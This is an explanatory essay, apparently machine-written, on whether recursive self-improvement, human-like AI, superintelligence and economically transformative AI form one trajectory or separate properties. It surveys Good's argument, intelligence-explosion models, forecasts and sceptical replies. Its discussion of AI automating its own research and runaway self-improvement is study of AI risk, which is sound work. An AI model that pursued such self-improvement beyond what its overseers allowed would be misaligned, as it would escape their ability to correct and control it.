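# Are self-improving, human-like, superintelligent and economically transformative AI one path or four?

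## What the four properties are and what separating them would mean

The largest AI companies say they are trying to build software with abilities at least as broad as a person's, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use the term to discuss at least four things: AI that improves itself, AI that resembles a human mind, AI that far outperforms people, and AI that remakes the economy. Many writers treat the four as stages of a single path, so anyone who reaches one can expect the others soon. Others regard them as separate properties that may arrive in any order, decades apart or not at all. To judge between these views, readers need to know which property a speaker means, and speakers do not always make that clear.

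On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the press that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. He added that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested. The foundation is a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles they haven't seen before.

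Both men were looking at the same results. In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test, a system enters a small game-like world without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Yet Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that on launch day the foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman never specified a definition. If he had OpenAI's charter in mind, he meant the ability to do economically valuable work, whereas ARC Prize looks for the ability to pick up new skills efficiently.

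Two researchers interviewed in Musser's Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, are more explicit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because there is no limit to the range of things people can ask them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to learn from the whole internet first. Each can accept the other's facts, since language models do take on tasks nobody trained them for and do consume far more text than any person reads. Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of a system's abilities, while Bach is talking about how the system acquired them.

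### The four properties

The classic statement of self-improving AI comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thus defined a level of ability, inferred self-improvement from it, and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow from self-improvement.

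Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI development and each gain helps produce the next. It ranges from a model writing code for the engineers building its successor, or producing training data for it, to a closed loop in which AI proposes, tests and builds its successors without human researchers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that existing systems already help in the first way, but they reserve the term for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, instead distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which AI systems acting as researchers build other, better AI, from "hard" RSI, in which a system rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. The broad definition covers both,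 because it requires only that each improvement help produce further improvement.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) sustains itself if its loop gain is 1 or more. Loop gain is the further improvement that one unit of AI improvement causes by speeding up AI research. A self-sustaining process could lead to an intelligence explosion, which is very fast growth in capability. If the loop gain is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, so RSI can be real and useful without causing an explosion.

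Human-like AI is the vaguest of the four properties, because AI can resemble people in three respects that need not go together.

One property is the range of abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar idea measurable. They took ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a psychological theory of human cognition and adapted psychologists' tests. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory.

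AI can also resemble people in how it learns. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" (quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*). On this view, if two systems play a game equally well, but one needed a million practice games and the other needed ten, the second is more intelligent, provided that its designers did not build the answer in.

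The last way an AI could be human-like is in its inner workings. According to the glossary of AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety, the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the thesis that programs can have "a mind in exactly the same sense human beings have minds". Performance is little evidence of how a machine works inside, because a machine could match the human range of abilities while being organised quite differently. For example, Musser notes that some people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, whereas Agüera y Arcas finds no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models.

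Superintelligence describes how capable a system is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The words "virtually all" exclude narrow superhuman ability, which machines have had for a long time. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best players at Go but could do nothing else.

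Genewein and colleagues keep the same breadth but require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts, not just individuals. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so a comparison with "humans" shifts as tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem for them.

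Suppose an AI far outperforms every individual chemist, lawyer and programmer, but a well-run company of 20,000 specialists still beats it on a ten-year project. It plausibly meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it does not meet DeepMind's. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum rather than a sharp threshold. They model it on a theoretical score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight.

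Transformative AI is the newest of the four ideas. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the term was needed because older ones, such as "human-level AI" and AGI, imply that human-like or general systems deserve most of the concern. Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a term that left open which systems deserve the most concern. He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change in society at least as great as that brought by farming or industrialisation. Open Philanthropy later issued a note to distinguish this very high bar from looser talk of "transformative technologies".

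Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which any one of three descriptions satisfies:

- AI able to do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI able to do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or over half of all wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology that itself drives such a transition.

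He concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The job-market description concerns what AI *can* do, so a system that could do most of the world's jobs but never left the laboratory would meet it, even if nothing outside the laboratory changed. The shorter definition concerns the effects AI has, and this sense makes transformative AI a distinct property rather than another level of ability.

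Set side by side, the four turn out to be different kinds of thing.

| Property | Kind of thing | Where one would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | A process | How AI research gets done, and whether its gains speed up the next round |
| Human-like AI | A resemblance | Range of abilities, way of learning or inner workings, beside those of people |
| Superintelligence | A level of ability | Performance in nearly all cognitive domains, beside the best humans or large organisations |
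| Transformative AI | An effect on the world | Output, work and institutions, beside the changes of the Industrial Revolution |

The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Transformative AI* contrasts AGI and superintelligence, which are defined by capabilities, with transformative AI, which is defined by effects. Testing a model in isolation therefore cannot show that it has had transformative effects.

### Three kinds of separability

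The four properties can be different kinds of things and still depend on one another. For example, heating is a process and boiling is an effect, but heating causes boiling. "Separate" can mean three things.

*Logical separability* means that something could have one property and lack another without contradiction. For example, someone can own a piano without being able to play it. A single coherent case, even a hypothetical one, is enough to establish logical separability.

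*Causal separability* means that one property does not cause another. Swallows and ripe strawberries both appear in early summer, but the swallows do not ripen the strawberries. Deciding whether two properties are causally separable requires evidence about mechanisms; imagining one without the other is not enough.

*Temporal separability* means that two properties need not arrive close together. Whoever plants an oak will cause shade, some decades later.

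The oak example shows why causal and temporal separability need different names, since a strong causal link can go with a long delay. Sarma and colleagues base their account of forecasting on such delays. They distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products contain it; and when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Conversely, as in the strawberry example, two of the four properties might arrive together because of a common cause, such as cheaper computing power, without either influencing the other.

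Many arguments about AGI go wrong by switching between these senses. Someone who believes in a single path can consistently accept that all four properties are logically separable, because the belief is about what will happen, not what is conceivable. Similarly, a long delay between capable AI and economic change would not show that capable AI can't cause that change.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

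One property is *sufficient* for another if having the first guarantees having the second. It is *necessary* if nothing can have the second without it. Being a square is sufficient but not necessary for being a rectangle, while oxygen is necessary but not sufficient for an ordinary fire. Saying that superintelligence is necessary for transformative AI is therefore the same as saying that being transformative is sufficient for an AI to be superintelligent.

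Each of the four properties might imply each of the other three, which makes twelve possible implications. An implication can hold in one direction and fail in the other. For example, evidence that a superintelligence would transform the economy is not evidence that only a superintelligence could.

A single path could exist with only six of the twelve links. Suppose that human-like AI led to RSI, RSI to superintelligence, and superintelligence to economic transformation. Chaining these three links gives three more (human-like AI would lead to superintelligence, for instance), and the six reverse links could all fail. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* follows much of this chain. The article offers flexible, humanlike reasoning as one answer to the question of what is missing, treats a system's ability to redesign itself as what counts, and then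 raises the question of what would still separate such a system from superintelligence.

Few people expect any one of these properties to guarantee another. Karnofsky, for example, thinks that a superintelligence would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative. Most of the twelve claims have a strict version, that the first property guarantees the second, and a practical version, that the first makes the second much more likely. One good counterexample refutes the strict version. The practical version is harder to refute and is usually the one that matters for planning.

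### How one word came to cover all four

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, but almost nobody noticed, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed it again when a group of researchers needed a title for a book. They wanted to distinguish their goal from "narrow" AI that filters spam or reads postcodes, and they could do that without saying exactly what general intelligence was.

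In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner collects definitions that have appeared since, and they emphasise different things. Google DeepMind's requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so it is about the range of abilities. Chollet's is about learning. An early one by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", which concerns its inner workings. One of OpenAI's definitions describes systems generally smarter than humans, a step towards superintelligence, and another, in its charter, is about outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work".

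The charter's wording still describes an ability. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft treated AGI as an economic result. According to a report in The Information, relayed by jasmi.news, the contract counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to bring in $100 billion in profits. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced that trigger. Toner's list of definitions omits RSI, but the catalogue of AGI definitions in Sarma and colleagues includes both RSI and transformative AI. Together, the two collections cover all four properties.

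Toner does not think that early users of the term AGI were confused. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a point from far away, so pointing at it is useful. Once you are inside the cloud, pointing no longer tells anyone where to look. AI abilities are what she and others call jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so the best systems now satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She advises people to name the milestone they have in mind and say why it matters. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and lasting job loss.

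Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" for anyone who only wants to say that AI still has a long way to go. She considers it vague but still distant enough to point at. The term became less useful for that purpose on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae explains that the word keeps federal law's definition of AI until Congress has a new one to consider. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter.

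Clearer definitions would not end the dispute either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk even when they use the same definition.

### What the common measurements measure

Three kinds of measurement recur in arguments about all four properties.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that passes it the tasks and manages its memory. Changing the harness can change the score greatly. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and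 colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI's figures for Astra, which AGI Society lists, include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The gap may reflect the model's strengths or just the difficulty of the two tests.

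A *capability index* is meant to supply the common scale by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version (AECI). Since no model has been tested on every benchmark, the method relies on overlaps in which benchmarks the models were tested on. A statistical procedure estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Genewein and colleagues call this benchmark stitching and consider it a sound basis for extrapolating trends. However, a single number hides jaggedness, since two models with equal scores may be good at different things.

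A *time horizon* expresses ability as a length of time. The idea of rating tasks by how long they take a person goes back at least to the researcher Richard Ngo. AISafety.info describes his scheme, in which a "1-second AGI" can do most of what a person does in a second and a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turned a similar idea into a measurement. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025. That figure is how long skilled people would need for the task, not how long the model worked. The model would fail at tasks of that length about half the time, so one could not rely on it for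 a five-hour job. The horizon is shorter if one requires a higher success rate.

All three instruments measure performance on tasks chosen in advance, so they are most informative about levels of ability. A benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 also provides evidence about how a system learns, because it counts the actions the system takes in an unfamiliar setting. A long time horizon in software is relevant to RSI, since AI research consists largely of long software projects, but it does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. To measure economic transformation, one has to look beyond tests to what firms buy, whom they employ and how much they produce.

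## The case for a single trajectory

People who see a single path argue that self-improvement brings about the other three properties. On this view, AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, the faster research produces systems that surpass people in nearly every domain, and those systems transform science and production. AI gains a human-like range of abilities along the way, because a system that outdoes people at almost everything can also do almost everything they do.

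In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) calls this the "superintelligence perspective" and splits it into three expectations. The first is that AI systems will probably do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that the feedback will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this process will soon produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Williams himself is sceptical. He points out that each expectation combines a view about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale, so someone could agree that AI will increasingly build AI and still think the process will take fifty years.

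The blogger thezvi holds this view, which he calls being "ASI pilled", after artificial superintelligence, in *The Three AI Pills*. It means expecting AI to do nearly everything better than people do, within the lifetimes of people now alive. AI would take a worker's job and then the job the worker moved to, unless the new job required an actual human. He contrasts this with a milder view, in which AI does most digital work and growth accelerates but daily life looks much as it does today. He thinks the milder view wrongly assumes that the value of intelligence levels off near the human level.

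### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument of 1965 is short enough to set out in full, with one premise that he left unstated (the fourth):

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any human.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine.
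5. So it can design a machine better than itself, which can do the same in turn.
6. Therefore machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third follows from a definition and an obvious fact. The last step, the explosion, doesn't follow from the premises alone, because they don't specify how large each gain is or how long it takes, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. With a loop gain below 1, machines could keep improving forever without an explosion, because gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one.

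In an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good started with a machine of unspecified ability, not a superintelligence as in 1965. The machine had only to be "good enough" to work on designing a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work any longer. Present-day holders of the view mostly argue in the same order, starting with machines that improve machines and deriving everything else from that, including the economic transformation.

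### From automated coders to superintelligence

The best-known modern version is AI 2027, a scenario whose lead author is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers, then the best human AI researchers, and then people at cognitive work in general, with each stage speeding up the next. At one point the scenario has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher thinking at 57 times human speed, which equals the thinking time of almost 19 million people. Research would not speed up in proportion, because the copies compete for the same chips to run experiments and many of them would have the same ideas. Its authors do not all forecast the date in the title. Eli Lifland, for example, has put his median nearer to 2031.

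In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues made the argument more cautiously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

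They describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, the effective research workforce grows, which then builds better systems. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Faster chips, for example, ran better chip-design software. But people still did most of the design work, so the feedback affected only part of the process. Once AI substitutes for researchers on a growing share of tasks, each advance speeds up a growing share of the work on the next one.

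The final link is from superhuman systems to a changed world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom.

### Why one ability would bring the others

Three considerations support the chain. One is that engineers now build single systems that can do many tasks. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists earlier AI victories over people, including Deep Blue's at chess in 1997 and Libratus's at poker in 2017. Like AlphaGo, these systems each played one game, and their success did little for any other task. A large language model can write code, answer physics questions and suggest a diagnosis. If one general method produces all these abilities, improving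 that method should improve many of them together.

Much recent progress fits this description. Chan and colleagues explain that models in mathematics and coding generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from which attempts succeed, so they no longer depend on human examples. The method works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. How far abilities rise together is an empirical question.

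Good's second premise, brought up to date, is that AI research is a cognitive task, so AI that can do cognitive tasks in general can do AI research. Proponents of a single trajectory now usually add that AI research may be automated before most other work. Chan and colleagues give several reasons: it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, the first company to automate it gains a large advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If so, the self-improvement loop can start without a complete human-like system, while AI is still poor at many other things. Hastings-Woodhouse reports one researcher's suggestion that AI research might be the only thing people need to automate to reach superintelligence.

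Software can also be copied at little cost. Training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, so a company that has trained one automated researcher already owns the hardware to run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. They add that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

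### How copying becomes explosive growth

Economists have a formal version of the last argument. In an ordinary economy, the proceeds of growth can buy more machines but not more workers. Without extra people to run them, extra machines add less and less output, which limits growth. If AI can replace labour, this limit disappears, because the proceeds can also buy AI to do the workers' jobs.

Output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital, now including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. If society reinvests a share *s* of output, the stock grows at the rate *s* × *A*, ignoring wear and tear. For example, if each unit of capital yields a quarter of a unit of output a year and society reinvests a fifth of output, the economy grows exponentially at a steady 5% a year. But some of the AI workers do research, which raises *A* and therefore the growth rate. If technology became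 six times as productive, the economy would grow by 30% a year and double in less than three years.

The economist Tom Davidson set out this mechanism in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises it as a second feedback loop. Economic growth has traditionally come from a loop in which more ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson adds one in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. He put the probability that human-level AI arrives in time for 30% growth by 2100 at more than 30%, but this estimate does not cover whether the growth would follow.

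The same reasoning applies inside an AI company with a fixed supply of chips. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Later doublings are harder, and how long they take depends on how much more research they need.

| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
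|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays exponential |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but in the top row progress still speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 in the top row, exactly 1 in the middle and below 1 at the bottom. After full automation, *r* is the loop gain. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. These come from historical data and are very uncertain. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

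Taken literally, the top row implies an impossible result, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 48 months. Growth that would become infinite at a definite date is called hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that hyperbolic growth is harder to get than economic models suggest, because the time needed to go once around the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes how far software is from its effective limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The single-path view requires only that the acceleration last long enough to reach superintelligence.

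### The forecasting record

Arguments like these are old, but they have gained a wider hearing because AI keeps improving about as fast as their supporters expected, or faster. Williams, despite his scepticism, thinks the record on capabilities favours the supporters over many of their critics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025.

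Kokotajlo's record rests on a scenario he wrote in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. A scenario contains many claims, so its success is less likely to be luck than a correct forecast on a single question, although scoring it leaves more room for judgement.

Supporters can also point to how fast AI is improving. Williams reports that METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, and cites METR's assessment that AI probably accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof.

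This forecasting record deserves weight, but it supports some steps in the argument much more than others. The Olympiad question concerned mathematics, where computers can check answers and the newest training methods work best. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario stops in 2026. People who correctly predicted fast progress in capabilities have earned some trust when they predict more of it. They have no comparable record on whether AI research can run without people, or on how quickly an economy absorbs the results of such research, because neither question has been tested yet.

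### How sure its holders are

Supporters of the view do not hold every part of it with equal confidence. Chan and colleagues are unusually explicit about this.

| Link | What Chan and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Most of the work within a few years, possibly all of it |
| Automation sets off an intelligence explosion | Possible, on preliminary and partly mixed evidence |
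| The explosion yields superhuman systems | It would rapidly yield "highly capable or superhuman" ones |
| Those systems transform technology | Companies would probably deploy them, but the effect might be modest |

The third link looks nearly certain, largely because Chan and colleagues define the explosion as a process that packs years of AI progress into months, which is bound to produce much better AI. The links before and after it are less certain. Current productivity gains have not reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching it. They also grant that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, factories need supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators have to give approval.

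Hastings-Woodhouse sees every reason to expect AI to eventually surpass humans at every cognitive task, but says it is unclear whether an intelligence explosion is likely or even possible. She cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but that AI is more likely to become useful to AI research gradually. She also reports a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described it as a feedback loop that could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. thezvi allows that some jobs may inherently require a human and that AI may not be good enough in odd corner cases.

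Someone can think every step on a path likely and still think the full path unlikely. If each of three steps has a 70% chance, given that the previous one has happened, the chance of all three happening is about 34%.

### Thorstad's objection and the reply to it

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic attack on the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but denies that there is good reason to expect self-improvement to carry them hundreds or thousands of times beyond it at an accelerating pace. He argues that this claim is extraordinary, so its supporters need strong evidence, far more than a demonstration that such growth is possible.

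Thorstad's main evidence is that research gets harder as it succeeds. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved medicines, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort to compensate for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He argues that the easy discoveries come first no matter who does the research, so AI researchers would run into the same difficulty as human ones.

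He adds that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources engineers put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

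Even real acceleration can stop. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Defenders accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that progress can still accelerate. As the top row of the first table shows, this can happen even if every doubling takes more work than the last, provided that the workforce grows faster than the work required. Thorstad knows that growth models already allow for this, and diminishing returns are only one of his several reasons for doubt. The disagreement is therefore about whether returns diminish slowly enough for progress to accelerate. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that they do, but these rest on limited data and simplified models, and they cover past progress, when people were doing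 the research. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in answer to recent sceptics, offers further evidence from machine learning and a new model of when strong growth would occur. It concludes only that the hypothesis still demands serious attention.

Slow components do limit the overall speed-up, but even a tenfold speed-up is very large, close to what the 2023 survey counted as an explosion. The limit also rises from ten times to a hundred if the part that resists automation shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth. The slow part may get faster too. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so later rounds of research might need less time for them. Nobody yet knows which tasks will resist automation longest.

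The argument from linear gains depends on the choice of scale, which weakens it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. He could fairly reply that a system able to handle tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as intelligent. Defenders can avoid that dispute by counting research output instead, since a great increase in research would matter however we measure intelligence.

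Thorstad's argument counts heavily against the most extreme predictions. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that those scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement with consequences for safety is credible. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Whether his objection defeats the case for a single path depends on how far superintelligence is from current systems. Growth might cover a few doublings before it slows, but over several dozen, even a mild rise in difficulty would compound at every step.

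## The case that none of the four implies another

Thorstad's objection is about how far self-improvement could take AI along the path. Other critics doubt that there is a single path. They see self-improvement, likeness to people, superintelligence and economic transformation as separate achievements that seem to belong together mainly because people picture AI as a person. Someone who gets cleverer usually also learns faster, works better and earns more, but software can have one of these advantages without the others.

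### AI research without a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the classic case. His target was the idea that an intelligence explosion needs an AI agent that rewrites itself. His argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI can gradually automate any human task.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
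3. So advances in AI can gradually automate all of AI research.

One system doesn't have to do all these steps. Designing chips, searching for better network designs, building benchmarks and inventing training methods are separate jobs, and a separate tool can do each. None of the tools has to be good at everything, pursue goals in the outside world or modify itself. Drexler thought a self-rewriting agent would be harder to build than such a collection of tools, so he expected the collection to come first. He could already point to programs from 2017 that tuned the settings of neural networks, discovered better training rules and found better network designs, although people still had to define the range of options the programs searched.

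*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes RSI in much the same way, as something AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware can do together. Genewein and colleagues add that the gains can come from better training data or a division of labour among many AI agents, even without better code and designs.

Drexler describes a collection of specialized services, which he calls comprehensive AI services. A translation service, for example, could contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering than any human translator has and still do nothing but translate. Other services would design spacecraft or prove theorems, and another would develop new services. Anyone who needed a new ability would order a new service instead of waiting for a general agent to learn it. Together the services could do whatever a general intelligence could do, without any part of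 the collection having to resemble a mind.

### Learning and competence

Drexler also objects to the usual definitions of superintelligence. Good and Bostrom both define it by what a system can do, but people often use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. Learning and ability usually go together in people, who learn by doing. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug. She would still be brilliant, but she would learn nothing more.

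AI systems normally learn skills separately from using them. A company can train a model and release a fixed version, which uses its skills without adding to them. A company can also pool the experience of thousands of self-driving cars, train one improved system on it, and send that system to every car.

One hypothetical system outperforms every expert in every field but will never learn anything new. Another knows nothing yet but could master any field within a week. Only the first currently meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, would rank the second higher. Drexler argues that even a perfectly general learning method would not guarantee any particular skill, because learning takes time, data and computing power.

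Events since 2019 support only part of Drexler's account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors, and later used coding agents that wrote and edited entire files. These agents run on general-purpose language models, which are very different from the narrow search programs on his list. Breadth has turned out to be useful, or at least convenient, for AI research, which is some evidence that a wide range of abilities and RSI are linked in practice. But his main point still holds, because none of these agents improves AI by rewriting itself. They contribute to a research process that also involves people and other tools.

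### Why AGI might not be a milestone

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that building AGI would mark no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was unmistakable to its makers and whose use had immediate consequences. If a company built AGI, they argue, observers would disagree about whether it had succeeded, because no level of ability has special significance, and the economy would look much the same the next day.

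Their central distinction is between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do on a specified task, and power is what its surroundings allow it to change. An AI might know more medicine than any researcher and still be unable to do a medical researcher's job, because no society should or will let it run large experiments on people. They make the same point about steam power, which did not give the Roman Empire an industrial revolution. Transforming an economy also depends on laws, products and organisations, so nobody can tell when a model is released whether it will have transformative effects.

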